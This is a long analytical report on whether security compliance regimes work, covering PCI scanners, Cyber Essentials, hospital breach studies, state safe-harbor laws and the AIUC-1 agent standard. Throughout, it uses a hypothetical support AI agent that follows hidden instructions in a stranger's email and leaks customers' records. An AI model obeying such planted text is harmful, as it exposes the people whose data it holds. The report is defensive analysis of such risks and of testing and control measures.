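| Flaw | Scanners, of six, that certified the shop only once the flaw was gone | Live sites with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Default database password | 6 | 0% |
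| Folders that anyone can browse | 6 | 0% |
| Debugging feature left on | 6 | 4% |
| Outdated remote-login software | 4 | 9% |
| Database open to the internet | 2 | 5% |
| Security certificate for the wrong site | 1 | 3% |
| Server details visible | 1 | 21% |
| No check on outside scripts | 1 | 63% |
| Sensitive information sent unencrypted | 0 | 14% |

The flaws that every scanner refused to pass were rare in real shops, while the most common flaw got past five scanners out of six. This is roughly what one would expect if merchants fix the flaws their scanner requires them to fix, but the pattern could have other causes. Software makers have changed many unsafe default settings, browsers warn customers about bad certificates, and the live sites may have used other scanning companies.

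The council already tests scanning companies on flawed websites before approving them. It could test assessors in the same way by building a support agent that obeys hidden instructions and seeing which assessors notice. It would need fresh attacks for each test, for the same reason that it keeps changing its websites.

Both studies predate version 4.0, so the 86% is not an estimate for today's shops, and the council may have fixed some of the 46 problems. Version 4.0 added the rules on software accounts. For many requirements, it also states an objective that a company may meet in its own way. This should help when wording ages as "CGI scripts" did, but it requires more judgment from the assessor. In 2025, PCI SSC's *New Guidance* allowed assessors to use AI to review documents and draft reports, while warning that it can introduce false positives and incorrect assumptions. An assessor's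 AI that reads a merchant's documents is reading text that somebody else wrote, so it needs the same protection against hidden instructions as the support agent.

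## Cyber Essentials, hospitals and banks: what compliance did to breaches and effort

Few real shops had the flaws that every payment card scanner rejected, which is some evidence that enforced checklists work. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme offers stronger evidence, because it requires only five basic controls and researchers have tried to measure what they prevent. Two studies of US hospitals add years of breach records. Banks and US states, which answer to several regulators, complain mostly about the time compliance takes.

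### Five controls against 200 software flaws

Cyber Essentials grew out of government investigations into attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, according to Anne W in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The investigators concluded that one or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing:

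- firewalls
- secure settings on computers and network equipment
- control over user accounts
- protection against malware
- security updates

Cyber Essentials launched in June 2014. For the basic certificate, a company completes a self-assessment, which its board signs off and an assessor reviews. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. Both certificates last a year, and suppliers need one for some government contracts.

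*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, tested what the five controls stop. The team drew a random sample of 200 flaws from 10,488 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They then used interviews and network reviews at four small and medium-sized firms (a finance company, a specialist scientific group, a web developer and a hotel business) to find which flaws applied to each. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would stop someone from exploiting each flaw remotely with widely available tools.

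Of the 200 flaws, 137 applied to at least one firm.

| Effect of the five controls | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29.2% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm had to wait for a software or hardware maker to release a fix. The two remaining failures came from faults that nobody could repair. Results were similar across the four firms, with full mitigation of 62% to 72% of the flaws that applied.

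The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned from a consultancy, gives a more flattering figure. Citing an earlier report on this research, it says the controls mitigate 99% of internet-originating vulnerabilities. That figure appears to count partial mitigation as success, since 135 of 137 vulnerabilities mitigated at least partly is 98.5%, even though a firm waiting for a fix is still exposed.

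Such and colleagues assumed that the firms would apply the controls almost perfectly, and they left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks. The UK government also paid for the work. Even so, full protection against about two thirds of common remote attacks is a good result for five basic measures.

### Forty-five real attacks

*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses reports of 45 real incidents supplied by a security company, which show what attackers do more directly than a list of software flaws does. For each incident, the researchers diagrammed the events that had to happen for the attack to succeed and marked where a control could have stopped it.

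At the earliest steps of the attack, the five controls alone would have been enough in 25 cases. Another 19 needed a combination of the five and something else, and one needed only a control from outside the scheme. Across the whole first phase of each attack, the five controls alone would have been enough in 17 cases, and the other 28 needed a combination.

The most useful additions were logging and monitoring, which would have helped in 26 incidents, and staff education, which would have helped in 23. The researchers also recommended backups, mainly for ransomware. Cyber Essentials aims to prevent attacks and doesn't cover recovery, so a company can hold the certificate and have no way to restore its files.

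The two studies differ on which of the five controls matters most. Security updates came first in the study of software flaws and last in the study of incidents, where they were relevant to 19 cases, compared with 39 each for firewalls and secure settings. The samples probably explain this. Updates fix software flaws, so a catalogue of flaws favours them, whereas many of the real attacks began with a phishing email. An evaluation based on the same catalogue would also miss most of the value of restricting an AI agent's permissions.

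Badva and colleagues worked backwards from attacks whose course they already knew, and it is easier to identify which control would have stopped an attack than to have that control working when the attack happens. They also did not compare certified companies with uncertified ones.

### What 92% fewer claims can show

In October 2024 the UK's cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, announced that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. Clark said in the government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that it had always believed the scheme improved security, and that "we can now prove that it does".

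Anne W says the 92% figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification. DSIT's evaluation, published the same day, gives an older NCSC figure of 80% fewer claims, based on 2022 data. If both are right, certified organisations went from making 20% as many claims as the comparison group to 8% as many in a short time, with the same five controls. Anne W doesn't give the number of claims, so a handful of incidents could account for this big change.

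Self-selection could inflate either figure. A company that seeks a certificate may already update its software and train its staff. Certified companies may also be less likely to claim after an attack. The free policy covers only £25,000, and some companies told the evaluators that they already had better insurance. A company that paid for its policy has more reason to remember and use it.

Let e be the share of claims that the controls really prevent. Let b be the certified companies' underlying risk compared with everyone else's, and f their relative likelihood of claiming after an attack. Then

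observed reduction = 1 − (1 − e) × b × f

The table shows how large e must be to produce the reported 92%, under invented values of b and f.

| Underlying risk (b) | Likelihood of claiming (f) | Claims the controls prevent (e) |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 92% |
| Half | Same | 84% |
| Half | Half | 68% |
| A quarter | Half | 36% |

Modest differences between the groups would therefore leave most of the effect unexplained. For them to explain all of it, b × f would have to be 0.08, which means that certified companies would have made about one claim for every twelve from other companies even without the controls. That seems unlikely, so the controls probably prevent a good share of claims, but the insurer's figure isn't enough to calculate that share.

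The evidence is mixed on whether certified companies were already unusually careful. Certified companies rated how far they would have adopted each of the five controls without certification, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If they were right, certification added little to their security, though DSIT warns that they may have overestimated themselves. But 35% said they first certified mainly because a contract required it, another 17% mainly because a customer did, and only 16% mainly to improve their security. Companies that were required to certify are less likely to be unusually careful, though firms that win government contracts may still differ from the rest.

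Comparing reported attacks instead makes certification look harmful. DSIT cites an earlier survey in which 50% of certified organisations had noticed someone targeting them in the past year, compared with 24% of those that had never been certified. Certified organisations probably notice more attacks, or had more to steal in the first place. Such differences can distort an insurance comparison just as badly.

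Clark also said that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. When the evaluators asked certified organisations about this, 8% had noticed a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% said it was too hard to tell.

The evaluation can't settle the matter, because it relied on surveys and interviews and did not count successful attacks. The evaluators surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. They reached the holders largely through the firms that certify them and did not match the two groups in detail.

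Only about 31,000 organisations, fewer than 1% of those eligible, held a Cyber Essentials certificate in February 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

### Time lost and saved

Cyber Essentials directed some organisations' effort towards real risks, including some they should already have known about. A large business told the evaluators that the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 machines nearing the end of their working life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. A charity said that its staff no longer needed extra meetings before taking basic security measures, because they could point to the criteria.

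Other certificates don't guarantee these basics. The evaluators surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but had never held Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small, but the result fits ISO 27001, under which each company decides which controls it needs.

The scheme also saves buyers some time. Certificate holders that vet their own suppliers spent an average of 264 minutes on a supplier without the certificate. They estimated saving 58 minutes if the supplier had the basic certificate and 84 if it had Cyber Essentials Plus. These are rough guesses, and only about half of these buyers reported saving any time on a supplier with the basic certificate.

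About three quarters of suppliers said that certification reduced the work of proving their security to customers, and one large employer no longer had to fill in questionnaires that could take four hours. But another large company complained that none of the questionnaires it received let certified suppliers skip the remaining questions, so the certificate added to its paperwork.

### A yearly review that may not reach agents

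The government reviews the Cyber Essentials technical requirements every twelve months, far more often than the AICPA or ISO revises its rules. The first major update came in 2016. But the five controls are the same as in 2014, and Anne W defends keeping them, arguing that even sophisticated attackers still exploit basic weaknesses.

The defence is fair for firewalls and passwords but works less well for the subscription company's support agent. DSIT's description of the user access control says a company must assign accounts to "authorised individuals only" and give each user only the access their role requires. Limiting access by role would be a good rule for the agent, but the wording seems to be written for people, as does SOC 2's guidance on access reviews.

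The control on security updates covers known problems "for which fixes are available", so it leaves out prompt injection. A yearly review gives reviewers a chance to address this quickly by adding a sentence that limits what software may do on a stranger's instructions, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

### Hospitals that invest before a breach

Cyber Essentials holders mostly describe their own security. In US hospitals, researchers could compare spending with recorded breaches. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, distinguished proactive investments, which a hospital makes before a breach, from reactive ones, which it makes afterwards. They studied 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson, in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*

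The researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate of breaches. A hazard ratio of 0.9 means the breach rate is 10% lower. In one version, they converted each hospital's security products into estimated costs and recorded whether a relevant law applied.

| Factor | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Each unit of proactive investment, without a law | 0.960 |
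| Each unit of reactive investment, without a law | 0.998 |
| A law, for an organisation with no investment | 0.212 |
| Extra multiplier on each unit of proactive investment where a law applied | 1.032 |

Without a law, each unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4% lower breach rate, while reactive investment made no clear difference. Where a law applied, the benefit of proactive investment shrank to about 1% (0.960 × 1.032 ≈ 0.99). Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary investment does more good than investment under outside pressure. A possible reason, given in Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, is that an organisation under a mandate may try to satisfy the mandate and skip its own analysis of threats.

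That would be diverted effort, and critics of compliance could reasonably cite it. However, the law was associated with a 79% lower breach rate for an organisation that had made no investment of its own. A simpler explanation is that the law had already pushed organisations to fix their most obvious weaknesses, which left fewer breaches for each further investment to prevent. Those smaller returns are not an argument against requiring the first fixes.

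The evidence for the weakening effect is also thin, since the estimate is less than two standard errors from zero. The researchers included a statistical correction for self-selection, but they could not randomly assign early spending to hospitals or laws to places. Hospitals that invest before a breach may be better run in other ways. The study is good evidence that early investment is associated with fewer breaches, but weaker evidence that legal pressure makes that investment less effective.

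### Buying security technology and using it

A larger study, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), combined records from 2005 to 2013 on about 80% of US hospitals. The data covered 5,882 hospitals in the final year and included 938 breaches. The study measured investment by counting how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, from antivirus software to iris scanners.

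The researchers expected hospitals with more technologies to have fewer breaches, but found that they had more. At the start of the period, each extra technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach. Security products are unlikely to be the main cause. Hospitals with more data to protect may buy more of them, and some products help staff notice breaches that would otherwise go unreported. The researchers also suggest that publicity about new systems attracts hackers. To test whether breaches had prompted the purchases, they compared investment and breaches in different years, and the results hardly changed.

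Their main explanation is that some hospitals adopt technology symbolically, to look respectable to regulators and other outsiders, while others adopt it substantively, by building it into daily work. A symbolic adopter might buy an identity management system and never train anyone to use it.

Angst and colleagues inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters, since nobody had observed it. They used a growth mixture model, a statistical method that sorts cases into hidden groups by how they change over time. The model produced one group whose breach risk rose steeply and another whose risk levelled off after 2006. Hospitals in the first group tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or religious, part of smaller chains, and slower to adopt unusual technology. The researchers had predicted most of these traits for symbolic adopters, so they gave the group that name. They had also expected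 teaching hospitals to be in the first group, but teaching hospitals were more likely to be in the second.

By 2013 the model's predicted risk of a breach was 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group, up from a gap close to zero in 2005. Only 121 hospitals, about 2%, had a recorded breach in 2013, so if the model fits that year, the symbolic group contained no more than about 320 hospitals (121 divided by 0.378). The finding seems to concern a small set of hospitals in serious trouble, and provides little evidence about what most hospitals do with a compliance budget.

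The argument is also partly circular. The model grouped hospitals by their breach records, so it was bound to produce a group with a rising breach rate if any hospitals followed that pattern. Symbolic adoption could explain the rise, but so could poor funding or trouble at a parent company. The researchers also counted every hospital in a chain as breached when the parent was. They give this as one reason they found 515 breached hospitals between 2005 and 2010, compared with the 234 Kwon and Johnson had found.

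Security products did not clearly protect the substantive group either. In 2005, each extra product was associated with about 46% higher odds of a breach, and that association did not shrink later. In the symbolic group there was no clear association at first, but it grew by about 6% a year. The groups differ mostly in their overall breach rates. The study gives little support for the idea that security products work once a hospital uses them properly.

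The study also can't show that regulation causes symbolic adoption. All the hospitals were in the US, where federal health privacy law requires a baseline of security, so there was no comparison group without such a rule. The idea is still believable, and it applies easily to agents. If security were measured by counting products, a company that bought a filter for hostile prompts would look safer than one that cut its agent's permissions instead.

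### Banks and states with several regulators

Banks and US state governments often have to prove the same control to more than one authority, and several bodies have documented the resulting complaints. The banking industry has surveyed its security chiefs about the time they spend on compliance. In 2024, the White House's cyber office published a summary of comments on harmonising the rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted conflicting federal requirements in 2020.

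Security chiefs know best how they spend their time, but they and their employers benefit from lighter regulation, as do many of the companies that send comments to the government. Security chiefs also have to decide what counts as compliance. Regulators require a review of who can move customers' money, but that review is also ordinary security work, so two honest people could classify the same hours differently. The GAO has no comparable interest in the outcome, but its count of conflicts doesn't measure the hours spent on compliance.

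Some conflicts between rules are easy to resolve. If one agency requires a system to lock an account after three wrong passwords and another after five, a state can choose three and satisfy both. Other conflicts force a choice, as when a payment card rule allows 90-day password changes and NIST bans scheduled ones. Repeating the same evidence for several authorities may waste more time than either kind of conflict.

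Suppose a bank spends 100 hours reviewing access to its systems, then 20 hours preparing the evidence for each of five regulators, for a total of 200 hours. If the regulators agreed to accept one package, the bank would save 80 hours and lose no security. If they dropped the requirement altogether, the bank might stop doing the review and save all 200. A survey of security chiefs would show less time spent on compliance after either change, but only the first is clearly an improvement.

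FedRAMP rests on the same idea, and the time buyers save under Cyber Essentials is a small example of the benefit. But a harmonised rule can still be a bad one. If five regulators agreed on an access review that covers only employees, the bank would save its 80 hours, but its agents would still go unexamined by all five.

### Was the effort diverted?

Compliance diverts time only if it adds little security and the time would otherwise have gone to greater risks. Cyber Essentials mostly does not meet the first condition, because its controls stop many common attacks. Diversion is most likely at companies that already had the controls and certified only to win a contract. The certificate added little to their security, but they had few controls left to install, so they lost time mainly to paperwork. The evaluators did not ask what staff at these companies would otherwise have done with that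 time.

The hospital researchers measured breaches, while the bank surveys measure staff hours, and neither covers both. Combining their results would not help, because a hospital's breach record cannot show what a bank's security team gave up for compliance. A banker who reports spending half the week on compliance may be doing useful work, duplicating other work, or both.

None of this evidence measures the effect of compliance on AI agents. The hospital data end in 2013, and the Cyber Essentials surveys, which closed in December 2023, included no questions about agents. The surveys cited earlier report poor controls on agents' identities and credentials, but don't show that compliance work caused them.

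A researcher could measure the effect directly using the dates of yearly audits. Companies renew certificates at different times of year, so the researcher could record each month how many hours each security team spent on audit evidence, how many customer records its agents could open, and how often those agents followed instructions in a new set of hostile emails. If audits displace work on agents, that work should drop in the months before each renewal. Comparing each company with itself over time would avoid much of the self-selection that weakens the insurance figure.

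The researcher would also have to keep recording after the audit. If the team postponed a fix to the agent's permissions in March and finished it in May, the audit caused a two-month delay, during which a stranger could still have extracted customers' records. If the team never returned to the fix, the loss would be much greater. If the auditor's questions led the team to discover the agent's excessive permissions, the hours spent on the audit were not diverted at all.

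## State laws that make a recognised framework a legal defence

People who sue a company over a data breach often claim negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care of their data. A judge or jury must then decide what reasonable care required. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives the company an affirmative defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the ISO 27000 family, NIST's control catalogue or FedRAMP. The company has to prove this defence, but if it does, the claim fails even if a cheap extra safeguard would have prevented the breach.

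Compliance with the act is voluntary. TrustedSec's *Is Ohio Senate Bill 220 an Example for the Other 49 States* quotes the act's purpose clause, under which it is not intended to "create a minimum cybersecurity standard". But in practice, a company that wants the defence has to treat a framework as its measure of adequate security.

Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) lists nine states that limit liability after a breach, and six of those laws name particular frameworks or standards. Nevada's law is older than Ohio's, and since 2010 it has protected businesses that take payment cards and comply with PCI DSS, unless their gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach.

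### What Ohio requires

Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written security programme. The programme needs administrative, technical and physical safeguards, and its design must address "anticipated threats" as well as unauthorised access likely to lead to identity theft or fraud. Its scale must reflect five factors:

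- the company's size and complexity
- the nature and scope of its activities
- the sensitivity of the information
- the cost and availability of security tools
- the company's resources

A ten-person firm can therefore do less than a bank. The same factors count against a company that skips a cheap safeguard for sensitive data.

The company can rely on any listed framework or a combination of them. The list also includes the Center for Internet Security (CIS) controls, a widely used set of basic measures. PCI DSS counts only alongside another listed framework, and SOC 2 is not on the list. The defence applies to tort claims, such as negligence, but not to a customer's claim for breach of contract.

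Ohio gives a company one year from the publication of a framework's final revision to conform to it. This can be stricter than the certification system. Companies had three years to move to the 2022 edition of ISO 27001, but Ohio's deadline passed in October 2023. For the next two years, a company could still hold a valid certificate for the earlier edition, but it would have needed other evidence that it conformed to the new one.

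### A narrower law in Texas

Texas passed its own version, SB 2610, in 2025. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) protects companies only from exemplary damages, which courts award on top of compensation as punishment.

| | Ohio | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Businesses of any size | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees |
| What it blocks | Tort claims over a lack of reasonable security | Exemplary damages only |
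| Frameworks | A fixed list | A longer list, plus "other similar frameworks" |
| Adjustment for size | Five factors | Three tiers, by number of employees |
| Time to adopt a revision | One year from publication | One year, or until the revision's own implementation date if that is later |

Texas also accepts a "Service Organization Control Type 2 Framework", which presumably means SOC 2.

The tiers are easier to apply than Ohio's factors but cruder. A company with fewer than 20 employees must meet "simplified requirements", and the statute's only examples are password policies and staff training. It doesn't define a good password policy, so a firm might satisfy that part by requiring password changes every 90 days, which NIST now prohibits. Companies with 20 to 99 employees must meet the first group of CIS controls, and those with 100 to 249 must comply with a full framework.

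Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* calls the Texas law the weakest of its kind, because exemplary damages rarely arise in breach cases and small businesses are less likely to be sued. The law firm defends companies and favours broader immunity. Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) partly disagrees, citing recent suits against small and midsize businesses, some over breaches that affected few people.

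### Few court decisions

Eight years after Ohio's law took effect, no court appears to have decided whether a breached company met its conditions. Counsel Stack, a legal database, links only two decisions to the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018), and neither settles how the defence works.

In *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025), heard in the Court of Claims of Ohio, people whose data may have leaked from the state lottery argued that the defence in Ohio's act implied a duty to have reasonable security. The judge rejected this because the act expressly creates no right to sue, and dismissed the case. The lottery did not win by proving that it had followed a framework. The ruling suggests that plaintiffs can't use the act to sue a company that ignored every framework on its list, though they can still sue a private company for ordinary negligence.

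The other case concerns CBIZ, a benefits company that suffered a cyberattack. A federal judge let the negligence claim continue in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025). At that stage a judge assesses only the complaint, not the company's evidence, so the decision reveals little about the defence.

The lack of rulings is hard to interpret. Ohio's legislature expected the act to discourage some lawsuits and shorten others, according to Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025). The act may have had that effect, but companies may also be settling before anyone tests the defence, or may doubt that they could prove it.

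### The support agent in court

Suppose a stranger's email makes the subscription company's support agent send out the records of 500 Ohio customers, who then sue for negligence. The company holds a current ISO 27001 certificate.

The leak would probably count as a data breach if the records created a material risk of identity theft or fraud. Ohio exempts information that a company's "employee or agent" acquires in good faith for the company's purposes. The law uses "agent" to mean someone who acts for another. Even if a court extended the word to software, the exemption would end once the stranger received the records.

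The certificate would help with some parts of the defence more than others.

| The company must prove that | What the certificate adds | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| It had a written programme covering these records | Evidence of a documented system within a stated scope | Proof that the scope included the agent |
| It complied with the programme | An auditor's view from an earlier date | Records showing that the agent's limits were working when the leak happened |
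| The programme reasonably conformed to the 2022 edition | Strong evidence | A risk assessment that covered the agent |
| The design addressed anticipated threats | Little | Evidence that someone had considered hostile email |
| The scale suited the company | Little | An explanation based on the five factors |

The plaintiffs' strongest argument would probably concern the risk assessment. ISO 27001 requires a new assessment after a significant change, so they could argue that a company did not conform if it let an agent open customer records without one, even if it was certified. The company would reply that an accredited certifier had examined its system and that Ohio requires only reasonable conformity. Its position would be stronger if it had assessed the agent and the head of support had accepted the remaining risk, as the standard allows.

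Prompt injection had been publicly known since 2022, so the company would struggle to claim that it was unanticipated. The cost factor would also count against the company, since limiting each lookup to the sender's own record takes ordinary code and no expensive product.

A careful company could also lose the defence by failing to comply with its own programme. If its statement of applicability listed that limit on lookups and an engineer had switched it off in April, a leak in May would show that the company had broken its own rule. A company that had never written the rule down would avoid that problem, but it would have less evidence that it had guarded against anticipated threats. Utah's law is more lenient here because it requires only reasonable compliance with the programme.

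Companies that rely on other frameworks may find conformity harder to prove. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* notes that many of these frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. In Texas, even an ISO 27001 certificate might not prove conformity. If the subscription company had 40 employees, it would also have to meet the first group of CIS controls, and even if its defence succeeded, it would still have to compensate the customers.

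### Rewarding security or paperwork

Supporters argue that the Ohio law prompts data protection measures that businesses "may otherwise not take", in the words of ILN, a network of law firms. Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses* adds that such laws can spread good practice to industries with no security rules of their own.

Critics worry that the protection requires too little security. In June 2024, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a similar bill that would have covered local governments as well as companies. In his veto letter, reprinted in Radey Law's *Governor DeSantis Vetoes Cybersecurity Liability Protection Bill* (2024), he objected that protecting those who only substantially comply with minimum standards "incentivizes doing the minimum". The bill did require those seeking protection to adopt revised frameworks, according to the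 Florida Senate's *Cybersecurity Incident Liability* (2024).

Both effects can occur under the same law. Suppose a breach costs a company $1 million in tort damages and $500,000 in other losses, and a conforming programme gives it a 50% chance of proving the defence. The table uses invented figures to show how much the company would save each year from three choices.

| Choice | Saving without the law | Saving with the law |
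|---|---|---|
| Start a programme that cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 8% to 4% | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| With a programme in place, spend a week limiting the agent, which cuts the chance from 4% to 3% | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| With a programme in place, spend a week on records that raise the chance of proving the defence to 80% | $0 | $12,000 |

If the programme costs $70,000 a year, the law leads a company without one to start one, as supporters hope. A company that already has a programme now saves more by improving its records than by limiting its agent. Better records would not have kept any customer's data from the stranger, but they would make the customers less likely to get compensation. At least in theory, then, a rule can divert effort from limiting agents. Both effects should be much smaller under the Texas law if exemplary damages are as rare as Shook, Hardy & Bacon claim.

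Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. A researcher could try by comparing firms just below Texas's 250-employee cut-off with firms just above it, before and after September 2025. The researcher would need to record how each firm controlled its agents as well as whether it adopted a framework.

### When the framework has no rule for agents

The revision clause partly addresses the complaint that these laws protect companies for following an old list. It limits the grace period after a new edition is published, but not the time it takes to publish one. If the next ISO 27001 takes as long as the last one and appears in September 2031, Ohio's clause would require companies to conform by September 2032, two years before the old certificates end. That would shorten the wait for a control on prompt injection from twelve years to ten, if the new edition contains one.

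The clause is weaker still because companies can choose which listed framework to follow. If FedRAMP added a rule on agents next year, companies relying on FedRAMP would have a year to follow it. A company relying on ISO 27001 could ignore the change and keep its defence, so the framework that is slowest to change sets the minimum.

ISO/IEC 27090, the AI security guidance published in October 2026, might offer a way round this. Ohio lists the whole "27000 family", so a plaintiff could argue that adding a standard to the family revises the framework, and that companies must therefore follow the new guidance by October 2027. The company would answer that a new document does not revise the old ones, and that nobody has to follow 27090 to be certified. The company's reading of the law seems more natural.

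Ray (2022) offers a better reply to the critics in *Ohio's Data Protection Act and/as a Process-Based Approach to "Reasonable" Security*. Ray argues that the listed frameworks are based on assessing risk, so the act in effect defines reasonable security as a process. On that view, a company that never considered hostile email already fails to conform, even if the frameworks are not revised. This reading fits the text of ISO 27001 well. But it protects customers only if courts examine the risk assessment as well as the certificate, and even then the company may have accepted the risk.

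Utah deals with known threats more directly. Under its *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021), a company can't claim the defence if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedial steps in a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. Suppose a researcher showed the subscription company in May that hidden text could make its agent leak records, and the company still hadn't limited the agent's lookups in August. The company would probably lose the defence even if its framework had no rule for agents.

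Utah does not count a company's own risk assessment as actual notice. This avoids punishing companies for looking for problems. But a company could then identify prompt injection in its own assessment, do nothing about it and keep the defence, as long as nobody had warned it separately.

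## AIUC-1: a standard for AI agents that changes every quarter

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents that its publisher revises every quarter. Unlike SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, it requires suppliers to have outsiders try to make the agent misbehave. AIUC-1 is too new to be on Ohio's list of frameworks, and under Ohio's law a company can keep its legal defence by following whichever listed framework changes most slowly.

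The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes the standard, launched in July 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), its founders are Rune Kvist, the first product and go-to-market hire at the AI company Anthropic; Brandon Wang, who had founded a consumer underwriting business; and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AIUC both certifies agents and sells insurance for them, which has led to a dispute about its incentives.

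### How certification works

AIUC-1 covers six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, while Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* puts the number at more than 50. Both figures probably count requirements, which the standard splits into smaller controls. Requirement D003, for example, which limits what an agent can do with its tools, has at least four controls (D003.1 to D003.4).

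AIUC accredits outside auditors, and the supplier picks one. The auditor examines the supplier's policies and controls once a year, while AIUC runs technical tests every quarter. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman, the first accredited auditor. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the supplier's controls and help to close them. This is convenient for the supplier, but AIUC later tests and certifies the results of its own advice.

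ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI, separates these roles more. To issue accredited certificates under it, Sensiba needed approval from ANAB, an accreditation body that did not write the standard. Sensiba's provisional accreditation for AIUC-1 comes from AIUC.

### The support agent's permissions

The subscription company would first decide what to certify. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", according to Zeltser, a security executive, so the supplier chooses which software counts and which tools and data flows to include. Schellman suggests starting with the agents that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. The support agent would come first under that advice. But the company could submit a version that only answers questions and leave the version that pays refunds uncertified, which a buyer would notice only by reading the scope.

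AIUC does have a definition, which it proposed in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The support agent plainly fits it. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* also advises that an assessment cover the whole system around the model, including its instructions, tools, credentials and permissions. If AIUC required this of its own applicants, suppliers would have less freedom to choose a scope that makes them look good.

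AIUC cited the controls in this table in the response it sent a week after its 15 July 2026 release. The last column is a guess at how the subscription company might apply them.

| Control | Subject | Possible use for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| A003.1 | Scope of data access | The agent can open only the sender's record |
| B007.1 and B007.2 | Access control | Someone has to approve the agent's token |
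| D003.1 | Authorising and validating tools | The agent can look up, reply and refund, and nothing else |
| D003.2 | Rate or transaction limits | Each refund has a $100 cap, with a daily maximum |
| D003.3 | Tool-call records | The system logs every lookup and refund |
| D003.4 | Human approval, as a supplement | An employee approves larger refunds |
| D004.1 | Outside test of tool calls | A tester tries to get another customer's record or money |

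These controls address the agent's real weakness, and several are limits of the kind David C recommended. A memo might be enough under SOC 2 to justify giving the agent the whole database, but under AIUC-1 that justification would have to hold up when a tester tries to reach someone else's record.

AIUC advised the board that every agent should have "a unique, attributable identity". A buyer should check that the auditor required this of the support agent and did not accept a key shared with the billing system.

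AIUC-1 is weaker on human oversight than one might expect. AIUC's response describes two requirements as optional, one on reviewing high-risk outputs and one on ways for people to intervene, so a company can apparently be certified without adopting either. Yet in the same document, AIUC recommends that staff be able to pause an agent and that someone test whether the pause works.

### Hostile emails and the pass mark

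*AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer service agents, lists prompt injection and unsafe tool calls among the common customer service risks that the standard covers. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, says its own certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with tests at least every quarter.

The requirement most relevant to refunds is D004, which is mandatory and is reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*. At least every three months, outside experts must assess whether the agent's tool calls can carry out unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists similar quarterly tests for invented answers and for replies outside the agent's job. A tester could send the support agent the complaint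 with hidden white text and check whether the agent opens a stranger's record.

The Cloud Security Alliance found seven AI-specific controls in its own catalogue that AIUC-1's second-quarter version lacked. One is prompt injection "as a positive control", which seems to mean requiring a defence as well as a test. The Alliance helped to develop AIUC-1, so it is unlikely to be hostile to the standard, but it also has its own catalogue to promote. Leaving out the required defence may be sensible, for the same reason that FedRAMP's indicators don't prescribe a remedy. But then the test has to be good, and somebody has to decide how many failures are too many.

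D004 calls for a report on the risks tested, the methods, the findings and the repairs, with deadlines, but it sets no maximum failure rate. AIUC's response gives a worked example in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The report in that example includes "acceptance criteria", so somebody apparently sets a pass mark for each assessment, but the example gives no figure. AIUC also publishes no failure rates for certified agents in the response, and it leaves the final decision on whether the risk is tolerable to the institution that uses the agent.

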